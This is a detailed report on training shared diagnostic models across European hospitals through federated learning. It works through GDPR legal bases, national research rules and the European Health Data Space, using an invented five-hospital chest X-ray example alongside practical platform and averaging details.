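# Federated learning on health data under the GDPR: what it protects and what it leaves exposed

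## Health records, the GDPR and federated learning

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model across several sites. Each site keeps its own records and sends out only the results of its training. Hospitals use it to build diagnostic software from patient records that they cannot put in one place. In Europe the obstacle to pooling the records is usually legal. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, restricts what a hospital may do with information about its patients, and national health laws add further restrictions. Keeping the records at each hospital does not by itself take the work outside the GDPR, because each hospital still uses its patients' records and the results it sends out may still contain information about those patients.

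### Why one hospital is seldom enough

A diagnostic model learns from examples, and one hospital may have too few. A hospital that sees four cases of a rare lung disease a year needs twenty-five years to collect a hundred. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (Goldstein, Peñalba and de Salvador Carrasco, 2025) describes the same problem in brain cancer. The tumours varied so much, and laboratories prepared and stained the tissue in such different ways, that no single location held enough data to train on. The institutions used federated learning to train a model together without moving the data.

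A large hospital has a different problem, because its data come only from its own patients and machines. X-ray machines differ in exposure and image processing. If staff use a portable machine mainly for the sickest patients, a model can learn to recognise the portable machine and score well without learning much about lungs. Patients differ too, and a model trained mostly on people over seventy has had few thirty-year-olds to learn from. Staff may not notice these flaws until another hospital uses the model, because the first hospital's test images have the same quirks as its training images.

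The rest of this report uses an invented example. Five hospitals in five countries want to train a classifier, a model that sorts chest X-rays by whether they show a disease.

| Hospital (invented) | Country | Patients | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Germany | 12,000 | 40% |
| B | France | 9,000 | 30% |
| C | Netherlands | 6,000 | 20% |
| D | Spain | 2,700 | 9% |
| E | Finland | 300 | 1% |

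Together they have 30,000 patients. Hospital E could hardly train anything useful alone, so it has the most to gain from joining.

### Personal, pseudonymised and anonymous data

The GDPR applies to personal data, which Article 4 defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. Under recital 27, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, the Regulation does not cover dead people's data, though member states may make rules about it. Part of an old X-ray archive may therefore fall under national law only.

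A person can be identified indirectly, by a number or a feature specific to their body, as well as by name. Health data is defined just as broadly. Recital 35 includes the number that a health service assigns to a patient and anything learned from examining a part of the body, whether it comes from a doctor, a hospital or a device. A chest X-ray filed under a patient number is therefore both personal data and health data.

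Health data belong to the "special categories" of Article 9, along with genetic data and information about such things as religion and sexual orientation. The article bans processing these data, with ten exceptions that include explicit consent and medical diagnosis and treatment. Another exception covers scientific research, but it needs a basis in EU or national law that includes safeguards for the people concerned. Each country can also add its own conditions for health data, so the five hospitals may face five sets of rules.

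Ordinary care fits easily within the Article 9 exceptions. Training a classifier is harder to fit because it is a secondary use, meaning that it uses health records for a purpose other than the care for which staff made them. Hospital A took the X-ray to find out why a patient was coughing, and now it wants to use the same image to build software. Under recital 50, a new purpose must generally be compatible with the original one, and further processing for scientific research is treated as compatible. A research project still needs an Article 9 exception, however, and a project that mainly aims at a commercial product may have difficulty qualifying as research.

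Hospitals usually pseudonymise records before giving them to researchers, which means they replace the name and patient number with a code and keep the means of reversing this elsewhere. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, gives a lookup table and a secret key as examples of such means in *Pseudonymisation when and how to apply it* (2025). It also describes a hypothetical long-term health study in which a data centre gives research groups coded records inside a secure system, and a separate trust centre holds the means of matching codes to people. If the study finds a serious risk to one participant, the trust centre reverses the code and the hospital contacts the patient.

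Pseudonymised records normally remain personal data for the hospital that made them, because pseudonymisation deliberately keeps a way to re-identify patients. Hospital A can restore the names whenever it likes. Moving the lookup table to another department or organisation does not make the records anonymous. The EDPB's position in early 2025 was that pseudonymised data remain personal even when another party keeps the additional information needed to identify patients.

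In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that pseudonymised data are not personal data for every person in all cases, because the coding may effectively prevent an outsider from identifying anyone. The case concerned the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks. The Board had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank, and passed some of them in coded form to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court also held that the Board's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on the Board's own position when it collected the data, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

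The judgment concerned the separate regulation that binds EU institutions. The EDPB has since applied the same reasoning to the GDPR in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in July for public consultation. In one example, a hospital sends excerpts from patient records, which do not identify anybody in themselves, to an independent research institute. The institute decides for itself what to do with them and never sends them back. Whether the excerpts are personal data for the institute then depends on whether it could identify the patients. If the institute were working on the hospital's behalf, the excerpts would be personal data in its hands too, because the hospital's position would decide the matter for both. In either case, the excerpts remain personal data for the hospital, which can still identify its patients.

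The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, meaning data that do not relate to an identified or identifiable person. Deleting names from health records is seldom enough to make them anonymous, because the test is whether somebody could still identify the patient by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology available. Applying this test to a trained model raises separate questions.

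Some of the GDPR's wording may change. In October 2026 the member states agreed a negotiating position on reforming it. Their position would keep the present definition of personal data and clarify pseudonymisation and when a person counts as identifiable, according to *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

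### Controllers and processors

The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Those who decide together are joint controllers. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. If the five hypothetical hospitals agree to build the classifier and choose the method together, they look like joint controllers, and a company that runs a server for them on their instructions looks like a processor. The EDPB notes, citing earlier case law, that a party can be a joint controller without having access to the data. Each party's role depends on the facts of the project.

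Article 4 also defines "processing" broadly, covering practically anything one can do with personal data, including storing, consulting, altering and using them. Training a model on hospital A's own computers, behind its own firewall, is therefore processing. Goldstein and colleagues point out that federated learning's decentralised design exempts nobody from data protection law, and that the local training needs a valid legal basis like any other use of the data.

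### Models, weights, gradients and updates

Understanding what leaves a hospital requires a rough idea of what a model is. The kind discussed here is a large formula that takes in an image as a list of numbers and produces a score. Training adjusts the numbers inside the formula, called weights, and a real X-ray classifier may have millions of them.

An invented model with a single weight, *w*, illustrates the arithmetic. Its only input, *x*, is the whiteness of a patch of lung on the X-ray, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score, *w* × *x*, should be 1 for a patient with pneumonia and 0 for a patient without it.

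Suppose *w* starts at 0.5 and the hospital trains on one patient, who has pneumonia and a whiteness of 0.8. The score is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is 0.6 too low. A common way to measure the error is to square that gap, which gives 0.36.

The gradient is the direction and size of the change in the weights that would reduce the model's error on given records. (Textbooks usually write it with the opposite sign, as the direction in which the error grows.) For a squared error and this formula, it is 2 × *x* × (correct score − model's score). Here that is 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, which is positive, so *w* should go up. Training moves in small steps. A step of one tenth of the gradient raises *w* from 0.5 to 0.596, which brings this patient's score to about 0.48 and the squared error to about 0.27.

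After local training, a hospital sends an update, which may be the gradient (0.96), the new weight (0.596) or the change in the weight (0.096). Anyone who knows the starting weight and the step size can calculate the other two from any one of these.

None of the three looks like a medical record, but someone who knows the formula and the starting weight, and knows that the update came from one patient, can work backwards to that patient's diagnosis and measurement. For a patient without pneumonia the correct score is 0, so the gradient would be 2 × *x* × (0 − 0.5*x*), or −*x*², which can never be positive. The gradient here is 0.96, so the patient must have pneumonia. The correct score is therefore 1, and the only solution of 2 × *x* × (1 − 0.5*x*) = 0.96 between 0 and 1 is *x* = 0.8.

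Reconstruction is much harder in real training, because a hospital usually averages over many patients before it sends anything, and one equation cannot determine hundreds of unknowns. But a model with millions of weights supplies millions of equations. Goldstein and colleagues judge that reconstructing training data from updates is complicated, will only work for a fraction of the data, and may not be possible in most cases, though the odds depend on the set-up. An average over hospital E's 300 patients hides each of them less well than an average over hospital A's 12,000.

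### Training without moving the records

In the usual form of federated learning, a coordinator sends the same model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it on its own records and sends back an update. The coordinator combines the updates into a new shared model and sends that out again. Each cycle is called a round, and training continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the model performs well enough. In some versions there is no coordinator, and the hospitals exchange updates directly. The training algorithm determines how to combine the five updates, which have very unequal weight.

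Engineers call federated learning between hospitals "cross-silo" because a few organisations each hold a lot of data. The "cross-device" version runs on large numbers of phones or watches, each holding one user's data, and developers have used it to train speech models without collecting people's voice recordings. The risks differ because a hospital has staff who can secure its systems, while a phone's owner generally does not.

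Under the five hospitals' plan, nobody copies 30,000 patients' X-rays into a central store, so there is no central store to steal. Goldstein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a single breach would expose all the personal data used in training. Each hospital can also monitor more closely who uses its records and for what. But the plan still involves secondary use of the records, at five sites instead of one.

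Federated learning still shares model updates and, at the end, the finished model, and an attacker may be able to learn about patients from them. The finished model may have memorised parts of its training data. An attacker might try to reconstruct a record. An attacker who already has a person's X-ray might instead try to work out whether it was in the training data, which is called membership inference. If the model was trained only on patients with one disease, a successful attack would reveal the person's diagnosis.

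The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, and the Spanish data protection authority took up this question in June 2025 in *TechDispatch #1/2025*, a report by Goldstein and colleagues that the EDPS published. They advise against assuming that the exchanged updates or the resulting models are anonymous. They recommend a technical and legal analysis of each case at the inception of the system, so that safeguards are in place if the updates allow somebody to reconstruct personal data. The report is a technical briefing, and the EDPS says it does not imply a policy position.

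## Can the records be pooled lawfully, and what stops it

Pooling is the simplest way to train one model on several hospitals' records, so it makes sense to check whether it is lawful before building something more complicated. Suppose hospitals B to E in the invented example plan to send coded copies of their X-rays to hospital A in Germany to train the classifier on all 30,000 patients. Each hospital needs a legal basis for the new use, an exception to the ban on processing health data, and suitable safeguards. It also has to meet its own country's extra conditions. If records would leave the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the GDPR's transfer rules also apply. A hospital that fails any of these checks has to keep its records out of the pool.

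Much of the latest guidance comes from the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 1/2026* (2026) on scientific research. The EDPB adopted them in April 2026 and took comments until 25 June.

### A legal basis under Article 6

Any use of personal data needs a legal basis from Article 6 of the GDPR. For research, the EDPB names four main ones: consent, a legal obligation, a task in the public interest, and legitimate interest.

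A public hospital will usually rely on the public interest as its legal basis. This requires an EU or national law that gives it the task, though such a law can authorise research in a field without describing each study. Legitimate interest suits private hospitals better, because public authorities cannot use it for their official tasks. A private hospital has to weigh the research against its patients' interests, and the EDPB accepts that research often carries great weight, even when done for profit.

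Because research counts as compatible with the original purpose, the draft Guidelines require no compatibility test, even when a hospital gives its records to another institution for research. Both institutions still need a legal basis. A hospital can often keep the basis it relied on for care, but the EDPB warns that this may fail if that basis was consent or a legal obligation. If hospital B stored an X-ray because the law obliges it to keep medical records, that obligation does not cover training a classifier.

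### An exception under Article 9(2)

Health data need an exception from Article 9(2) as well. Four of the ten matter here.

Explicit consent is hard to collect for old records, because Hospital A would have to contact 12,000 people. If 40% replied and agreed (an invented figure), it would have 4,800 patients left, and they might well be younger or healthier than the rest. Patients can also withdraw consent later. Consent works better when a hospital asks at the time of care. If nobody yet knows the individual projects, the EDPB accepts "broad consent" to an area of research, such as oncology, provided the hospital keeps patients informed and adds safeguards such as independent oversight. Consent to "scientific research" in general is too vague. The EDPB also separates consent to take part in a study, which ethical rules may require, from consent under the GDPR, so a form that satisfies an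 ethics committee may not be valid for data protection.

The care exception covers diagnosis, treatment and the management of health or social care systems, and the people handling the data must be bound by professional secrecy. It fits a doctor reading a patient's X-ray, but fits poorly when hospital A trains software on a Spanish patient's X-ray for use on other people.

The public health exception covers purposes such as protecting against serious cross-border health threats and ensuring the quality and safety of care, medicines and medical devices. It requires an EU or national law with specific safeguards. A classifier built during an epidemic might qualify if a law provided for it, but an ordinary research project would be unlikely to qualify.

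That leaves the research exception, which must be based on a proportionate EU or national law. The EDPB lists German, French and Finnish statutes as examples of laws intended for this purpose, but says it has not reviewed them. Where no such law covers a project, the usual fallback is explicit consent.

A project can use the research rules only if it is genuinely scientific. The draft Guidelines give six factors: a methodical approach, ethical standards, verifiable and shared results, independent and qualified researchers, the aim of adding to general knowledge and wellbeing, and the potential to do so. A project that meets all six can count on being treated as research, and any other has to explain why it should be. Commercial interests are allowed. In one EDPB example, an AI start-up and a university study bias in AI models with outside funding, ethical review and a peer-reviewed paper,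 and the start-up may use the results commercially. The five hospitals would probably qualify if they wrote a research plan, obtained ethical approval and published their findings. A project that only tuned a manufacturer's existing product and published nothing probably would not.

### Safeguards under Article 89

Article 89 requires anyone using the research rules to protect the people whose data they use, in particular by using no more data than necessary. Researchers should work with anonymous data if that is enough and pseudonymised data if it is not. The five hospitals do not need names, but they do need to link each X-ray to a diagnosis. Because they would process health data on a large scale, they must also carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to patients and the measures to address those risks.

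Article 89's other requirements are less clear. Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani (2025), in *Federated networks and secondary uses of health data*, found no consensus on what "appropriate safeguards" means. The EU's Court of Justice had not interpreted the provision, and the data protection authorities had listed examples without giving criteria for judging others. The EDPB's 2026 draft has a longer list, including ethics boards, secure computing environments, encryption techniques and federated databases. The choice of safeguards still depends on each project's risks, and two careful data protection officers could reach different conclusions about the same project.

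A hospital that decides to reuse care records for research must also tell patients beforehand, early enough for them to consider objecting. If it has no contact details and cannot get them with reasonable effort, it can inform patients through its website, notices in clinics or patient organisations. The EDPB says hospitals should not knowingly delete contact details if they expect to do research later.

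### National conditions under Article 9(4)

The draft Guidelines do not cover the extra conditions that countries can set under Article 9(4), and the EDPB acknowledges that the GDPR does not fully harmonise the rules on research. The table compares the rules in four of the five hospitals' countries for a project that reuses existing hospital records.

| Country | Who approves | Is consent needed? | Time limit in law |
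|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | No national body for a hospital reusing its own records; an ethics committee usually advises | Not for the hospital's own research; usually yes for passing records to others | No general limit |
| France | The data protection authority (CNIL), unless the project follows one of its standard methods | No, but patients must be told and can object | Two months, which the CNIL can extend by two |
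| Netherlands | The hospital, usually after review by a committee | Yes, with exceptions | No general limit |
| Finland | Findata, a national permit authority, if records come from several organisations | No | Three months, extendable by three |

Germany's Health Data Use Act of 2024 lets a hospital use its own treatment records for research without consent. It generally forbids passing them to others unless the patient agrees or another law allows it, though publicly funded networks of health institutions can share records if the data protection authority approves. Dutch medical confidentiality law requires consent except where asking is not reasonably possible or researchers cannot reasonably be expected to ask, provided that the research serves the public interest and the patient has not objected.

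Finland passed a law on the secondary use of health and social data in 2019. Researchers with a permit analyse the records inside a secure processing environment, a controlled computing space, and cannot remove them. *Reality Check* (Fröhlich et al., 2025) reports that analysis results and model parameters cannot enter or leave these environments automatically, which at the time kept Finland out of federated analysis.

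Neither pooling nor federation therefore suits all five hospitals. Hospital A can train on its own records fairly easily but may not be able to send them anywhere. Hospital E can put its records into a Finnish secure environment but may not be able to take part in federated training. Losing hospital E would hardly shrink the data, but it has the most to gain from taking part.

The time limits in the table generally start once an application is complete, so they are a poor guide to the real wait. Fröhlich and colleagues write that meeting all the legal and ethical requirements can easily take one to two years. This is an estimate from practice, not a measurement, and three of the authors work for Novartis or Johnson & Johnson, companies that would benefit from faster access. The estimate is still plausible. After the approvals, the parties also have to agree on costs, intellectual property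 and liability, and Fröhlich and colleagues say the problems multiply with each additional party and jurisdiction.

If a project needs five approvals, and each independently has an 80% chance of arriving within six months, the chance that all five arrive in time is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The project will probably be late even if every authority is fairly prompt.

### Social care records

The hospitals may also want to know whether patients with a missed pneumonia later moved into a care home. A local authority, a charity or a private company may hold that information. One care home may record a patient's breathing in a coded field, while another has a note saying "tired after the stairs today". Software cannot compare the two until somebody has interpreted the note.

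Fröhlich and colleagues describe converting hospital data to a common format as complex, slow and prone to error, and some useful items have no place in the standard. Care records are less standardised to begin with, and they mix health information with details of a person's family, money and housing. The health details fall under Article 9. The other details may not, but they are still personal data and can be just as sensitive to the person concerned.

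National research laws written with hospitals in mind may not cover care providers. Finland's law covers both health and social care, which is unusual among the four regimes compared here.

### Transfers outside the EEA

All five hospitals are in the EEA, so sending records between them is not an international transfer. It becomes one if, for example, the central store is in the United States or an engineer there can log in and view the X-rays. The hospitals would then need one of the routes in Chapter V of the GDPR. The simplest is a decision by the European Commission that the country protects personal data adequately. Without one, they can use standard contract terms, after checking that local law would not make them ineffective. Explicit consent is possible in some cases, but it is one of several narrow exceptions that are poorly suited to a long project.

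### The European Health Data Space

The EU has tried to replace much of this patchwork with the European Health Data Space Regulation (EU) 2025/327. It requires hospitals and other holders of health data to make the data available for secondary use through public health data access bodies. Permitted purposes include health research that trains, tests or evaluates algorithms, including AI systems and software in medical devices.

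An applicant describes the project, the data and the safeguards. If it wants pseudonymised records, it explains why anonymous data would not be enough. It also has to show how the work complies with Article 6 of the GDPR. For data from several countries, it files a single application, which goes automatically to each access body concerned. Each body still makes its own decision, although it may recognise another's permit.

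An access body has three months to decide on a complete application and can extend this by three more. It then requests the records from the hospitals and normally has two months after receiving them to give the researchers access. If access bodies meet these deadlines, the two steps would take up to five months, or eight with the extension, plus the time the hospitals need to deliver the records. That would be shorter than the one to two years Fröhlich and colleagues describe.

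The researchers work in a secure processing environment and can download only non-personal data, after the access body has reviewed the request. They can be fined for taking personal data out or trying to re-identify patients, up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended once.

Under the European Health Data Space Regulation, patients can opt out of secondary use of their data at any time, without giving a reason, and can reverse the decision. An opt-out applies only to permits issued afterwards. Countries may allow exceptions for public bodies, and others with public health tasks, that need the data for purposes such as research of important public interest. The right covers only secondary use under the Regulation, so it does not seem to stop a hospital from training on its own records under national law,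 though patients who opt out may assume it does.

The Regulation supplies the legal ground that is often missing. The EDPB cites the Regulation's research provision as an example of EU law that can serve as an Article 9(2) exception for researchers relying on legitimate interest. The Regulation also lets countries set stricter rules for genetic and other molecular data and for data from wellness apps and biobanks, a list that does not include chest X-rays.

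The Regulation's minimum categories do not include social care records as such, though countries can add categories. The duties also exempt microenterprises, which employ fewer than ten people, unless national law includes them, so the smallest care providers may contribute no records.

The Regulation came into force in March 2025, but its chapter on secondary use applies only from 26 March 2029, so the hospitals have to use the national routes until then for a project that starts in December 2026. Genetic data, clinical trial data and some other categories follow in 2031. The Commission has until 26 March 2027 to set the technical requirements for secure processing environments and the templates for applications and permits. Countries have until the same date to name their contact points for cross-border requests.

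It is also unclear how the new system will fit with the general guidance on research. The Unesco Chair E2S (2026), a research ethics group at the University of Toulouse, commented on the EDPB's draft guidelines, asking how they relate to the Health Data Space and the EU's AI Act and whether the access bodies count as research infrastructure.

### Is the GDPR the obstacle?

Researchers often blame the GDPR itself. ERN EURO-NMD (2026), a European network for rare neuromuscular diseases, writes that the GDPR's principles "have made research more complex". The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports in *EDPB Guidelines on Scientific Research* that people in the life sciences tend to see data protection as a constraint. These are impressions, but the GDPR does ban the use of health data by default, and it requires impact assessments and notices to patients in every member state. It also allows fines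 of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Others emphasize differences in how countries apply the GDPR. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a policy think tank, complained to the EDPB of "persistent fragmentation in national interpretation", and Fröhlich and colleagues make much the same point.

The second explanation seems better. The GDPR treats research as compatible with the original purpose and allows it without consent if a law provides for that. In the five-hospital example, the most serious barriers to pooling are national rules: the German limits on passing records to others and the Dutch preference for consent. The Health Data Space also supports this explanation, because it leaves the GDPR's basic rules in place and adds an EU-wide law that grants access, which would not work if the GDPR itself forbade pooling.

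Still, the GDPR is partly responsible for the divergence. It leaves the research exception to EU or national law and lets countries add further conditions, so the differences were predictable. The pending Digital Omnibus reform may clarify some definitions, but a clearer definition of personal data would not make Dutch and German law the same.

Caution and weak incentives probably matter too, although the evidence is thinner. A hospital usually risks nothing by refusing to share records, but sharing them unlawfully can bring a fine and a scandal. Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani list inadequate incentives to share, along with strict and fragmented law, among the problems of central databases. Slow guidance cannot have helped. According to DLA Piper, the EDPB first announced its research guidelines in 2021, five years before the draft appeared. The Health Data Space changes the incentives by allowing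 fines for each day a hospital obstructs access and letting hospitals recover some of the cost of preparing the data through fees.

### Federation still needs a legal ground

Federated learning avoids some of these problems, but the local training still needs a legal ground. Jacquemin (2025), writing about a federated project on cancer in young people, notes that collecting and preparing the data at each hospital must also comply with the GDPR.

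| Check | Pooling at hospital A | Federated training |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis (Article 6) | For handing the records over and for using them at A | For training at each hospital |
| Exception for health data (Article 9(2)) | For handing over and for using them at A | For training at each hospital |
| Safeguards (Article 89) | For the copies, the sending and the central store | For local training and for the updates |
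| National rules (Article 9(4)) | On research and on passing records to others | On research; on passing data to others only if updates are personal data |
| Transfers outside the EEA | If the store, or anyone with access, is outside | If updates are personal data and go outside |

The most useful difference is in the fourth row. Hospital A's main obstacle to pooling is the German limit on passing records to others, which it may avoid by training locally. How much this helps depends on whether the model updates are themselves personal data. Hospital C would still have to deal with the Dutch consent rules, because they cover using records for research as well as sending them.

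Federation also helps with Article 89. Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani note that it avoids making a second copy of the records, which supports the principle of using no more data than necessary. Hospitals that propose a central pool may therefore increasingly have to explain why federated training would not be enough.

### When a secure environment is the better choice

A secure processing environment also keeps records from spreading, but it brings the researchers to one controlled copy. This is often better when they need to look at the data. If hospital C's X-ray system stored its images with black and white reversed, a researcher in a secure environment would notice on opening a few of them. In federated training, the researcher might see only that the model performs badly at hospital C. Fröhlich and colleagues say that the causes of bias or poor predictions are extremely hard to find without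 direct access to the data.

Pooling the records is also better when the hospitals cannot run a federation well themselves. Each site has to maintain its own computers and protect its own data, and Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani warn that some may lack the money or skills. A small hospital's data might be safer in a well-run national environment than on a server that one overworked employee maintains.

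Small groups of patients are another reason, because federated learning hides people partly by combining them with others. Jacquemin points out that this may not be enough to make results anonymous in rare diseases. In a secure environment, the intermediate results can stay inside and the access body can check what goes out. This does not solve the problem entirely, because the finished model still has to leave.

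Federation makes more sense when the law lets hospitals use their records but not hand them over, or when no single environment can accept all the data. The five hospitals will be in that position until at least 2029. After that, the Commission may provide a secure environment for data from several countries if two or more national contact points ask for one. Federation may also be preferable if patients or hospitals would not accept a central copy, however well protected.

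Federated learning can in principle be combined with secure environments. Each hospital's records would stay in one, and only updates would pass between them. Fröhlich and colleagues argue that the environments of the Health Data Space must allow this. The difficulty is that everything leaving an environment must be reviewed. A hundred rounds of training among five hospitals would produce 500 outgoing updates, and a large model's update may contain millions of numbers. Nobody can check those by eye, so the access bodies would need automatic checks and good grounds for treating the updates as non-personal data.

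## How to run federated training, and what leaves the hospital

Even if all five hospitals have found a legal ground for training on their own records, they still have a lot to do before the first round. Most published studies skip this preparation. According to *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), most research on federated learning in healthcare simulates it with one institution's data. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 107 healthcare studies, only ten of which reported real use across clinical sites.

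### Agreeing on the question

Hospitals training a shared model to find pneumonia on chest X-rays have to agree on what counts as pneumonia. One may use the radiologist's report and another the diagnosis code that staff enter at discharge. They also have to decide whether a patient with six X-rays counts once or six times, which affects how much influence each hospital has over the model.

*Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) suggests first checking whether federated learning will improve the model. It may not help with an event that each site has seen only once or twice, because nobody can gather the cases into one training set. The paper also recommends a written agreement that covers each party's role under data protection law, what happens when a patient or hospital withdraws, and how to report incidents.

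The agreement should specify who pays for computing, since training runs on each hospital's own machines. It should also specify whether anyone may try to identify patients from the results. The five hospitals would probably allow this only in agreed security tests.

### Mapping the records to a common format

The training software needs all five sets of records to be organised in the same way. Hospitals usually achieve this by converting their records to a common data model, which is a shared set of table layouts and codes. A widely used one is OMOP (named after the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership), which has separate tables for diagnoses, measurements and other kinds of data. After conversion, a given diagnosis has the same code in the same table at every hospital.

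Garcia-Dias and colleagues built FLIP, an open-source platform, and tested it between a site in the United Kingdom and one in Thailand, using synthetic chest X-rays. FLIP adds tables about images to OMOP. A researcher writes one query, which every site runs on its own database. The query can select X-rays by machine settings as well as by diagnosis, which would help the five hospitals if one of them used a portable machine mainly for its sickest patients.

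Süwer, Klemm and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net*, describe a more flexible platform, which they are deploying at ten hospitals in nine countries. Each site can keep its own data layout as long as the variables it shares have the same meaning and format. FL-Net rejects values that break the format rules and reports them to the hospital. It imported every record in tests on two public American datasets, but ordinary hospital records will probably cause more trouble. Manjah, Remacle and colleagues, in *Personalized Federated Framework for OMOP-CDM MultiHospital Data*, go further by letting each hospital prepare its data and design its model in its own way. They have tested this only on synthetic records and on one dataset split into parts.

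Data can pass every format check and still be wrong. A mistake in preparing images for FLIP once turned the X-rays sideways before they reached the model. Every score fell, but no error message appeared. The developers now compare the prepared images with the originals automatically.

### Installing the software

Each hospital installs software that fetches the shared model, trains it and returns the update. FLIP's software regularly checks the coordinator for approved jobs and makes only outgoing connections, so the hospital does not have to open its firewall to incoming traffic.

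The hospital still runs someone else's code inside the network that holds its patients' records. Ellrott and colleagues warn that this gives attackers more ways in and often requires exceptions to security rules. For example, an August 2026 security advisory, which Garcia-Dias and colleagues cite, describes a flaw in the federated learning component of MONAI, a medical imaging toolkit that several federated learning systems use. An attacker who has taken over the coordinator can use the flaw to run code on the participating hospitals' computers. FL-Net reduces this kind of risk by running each tool in an isolated container, without internet access by default.

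The choice of software also matters because many projects do not last. Ellrott and colleagues list six frameworks. Garcia-Dias and colleagues checked the public code of several frameworks in September 2026 and found that one of those six, OpenFL, was about to close and another, FATE, had not changed in a year. A third, TensorFlow Federated, is not ready for production use, according to its documentation.

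Each hospital should approve each project separately. In the current version of FLIP, central administrators cannot approve a project on a hospital's behalf, although the UK–Thailand test used an older version in which they could. In FL-Net, a hospital sees which variables and tools a project would use and can exclude individual patients before it agrees.

Most of this work happens only once per hospital. After that, a FLIP researcher needs to write one query, then adapt the training code and upload it. Ellrott and colleagues suggest starting with two sites and public or synthetic data, then fixing the versions of the data and the model before any large run.

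### Running a round

The usual way to combine the updates is federated averaging. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it at Google for training on phones. In each round, the coordinator takes a weighted average of what the participants send back:

new *w* = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight that hospital *k* returns, nₖ is its number of patients and n is the total number of patients, so nₖ / n is the hospital's share. The coordinator repeats this calculation for every weight in the model.

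For one weight that starts the round at 1.00, the five hospitals might produce these invented results:

| Hospital | Share | Weight after local training | Change | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.10 | +0.10 | 0.440 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.285 |
| C | 0.20 | 1.20 | +0.20 | 0.240 |
| D | 0.09 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.072 |
| E | 0.01 | 2.00 | +1.00 | 0.020 |
| New shared weight | | | | **1.057** |

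Hospital E changed the weight more than any other hospital, but its share is so small that the average barely moved. If E had returned the weight unchanged, the average would have been 1.047 instead of 1.057. The coordinator still receives E's 2.00 and can subtract the starting weight to get the full change of +1.00.

Each hospital can take many training steps before it sends anything. If the hospitals go through their records five times in batches of 100, hospital A takes 600 steps and hospital E takes 15. If each hospital instead took one step using all its records at once, the average would exactly match the result of one step on the pooled records. Longer local training loses that equivalence but needs fewer rounds, 10 to 100 times fewer in experiments by McMahan and colleagues.

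Averaging works only if the models start with the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained two models to recognise handwritten digits, each on a different set of 600 images. When the two began with different random weights, their average was much worse than either. When they began with the same weights, the average was better than both. This is why the coordinator sends out a shared model at the start of every round.

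Hospitals whose patients or machines differ a lot can still pull the model in different directions. *Safeguarding biomedical AI*, a 2026 review, calls federated averaging the baseline method but says it does worse on such uneven data. A variant called FedProx penalizes a hospital's model for moving too far from the shared one, which would restrain a change like E's. The resulting model's accuracy has to be tested separately.

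A round lasts until the slowest hospital finishes. FLIP's UK–Thailand test ran 50 rounds in about 11 hours. After the first round, each took about 12 minutes, almost all spent waiting for the Thai site, which had a slower computer. The British site finished in about two minutes, and the coordinator's work took about six seconds.

The updates in that test were only tens of kilobytes because the researchers kept a large existing X-ray model fixed and trained only a small final layer. *Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction* (2026) uses the same approach, and sending its full model would have taken roughly a thousand times as many numbers in each round. A smaller update gives an attacker less information, but it may still be revealing, since a single number can be enough to work out a patient's diagnosis.

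### Other ways to set up a federation

Some federations have no permanent coordinator. In Swarm Learning, the main published system of this kind, the participants' computers elect a new leader in each round to combine the updates. Garcia-Dias and colleagues preferred a central hub because it gives them one place to record approvals and monitor training, and makes it easier for small sites to join. They consider this a choice about governance and operations, not privacy, because patient records stay where they are in both designs.

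Patient records stay in the hospital under both designs, but the updates go to different organisations. Only one organisation sees hospital E's updates if there is a coordinator, whereas all four other hospitals may eventually see some of them if the leader changes. FL-Net has a central server that passes on encrypted updates, but a randomly chosen hospital runs the software that combines them.

Training across the five hospitals is horizontal federated learning, because they hold the same kind of data on different patients. In vertical federated learning, organisations hold different data on the same patients. For example, Hospital D might have the patients' X-rays, while a care provider in the same city knows which of them later moved into a care home.

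They would first have to match their records. A cryptographic method called private set intersection lets two organisations find the patients they have in common without exchanging their full lists. But hospital D can still learn from the match which of its patients use the care provider. Ordinary federated averaging does not work here, because neither organisation has all the variables that the model needs. In a common design, each organisation converts its data on a patient into intermediate numbers and sends those. These numbers describe one patient at a time, so they may reveal more than an update averaged over thousands of patients.

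Many research questions do not need a trained image model. If the hospitals only wanted to know whether smokers were more likely to have a missed pneumonia, they could use federated statistics. *DataSHIELD* (Avraam, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets a researcher send approved commands to each hospital and get back summary results. It reports that the combined result is in most cases mathematically identical to one from pooled data.

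By default, DataSHIELD blocks any table with a cell that covers fewer than three people, and any regression with more parameters than about a third of the number of patients. Hospital E could fit at most 99 parameters, and even hospital A could fit only 3,960. A similar limit would block an X-ray classifier with millions of weights at all five hospitals, so they cannot simply apply the safeguards of federated statistics to model training.

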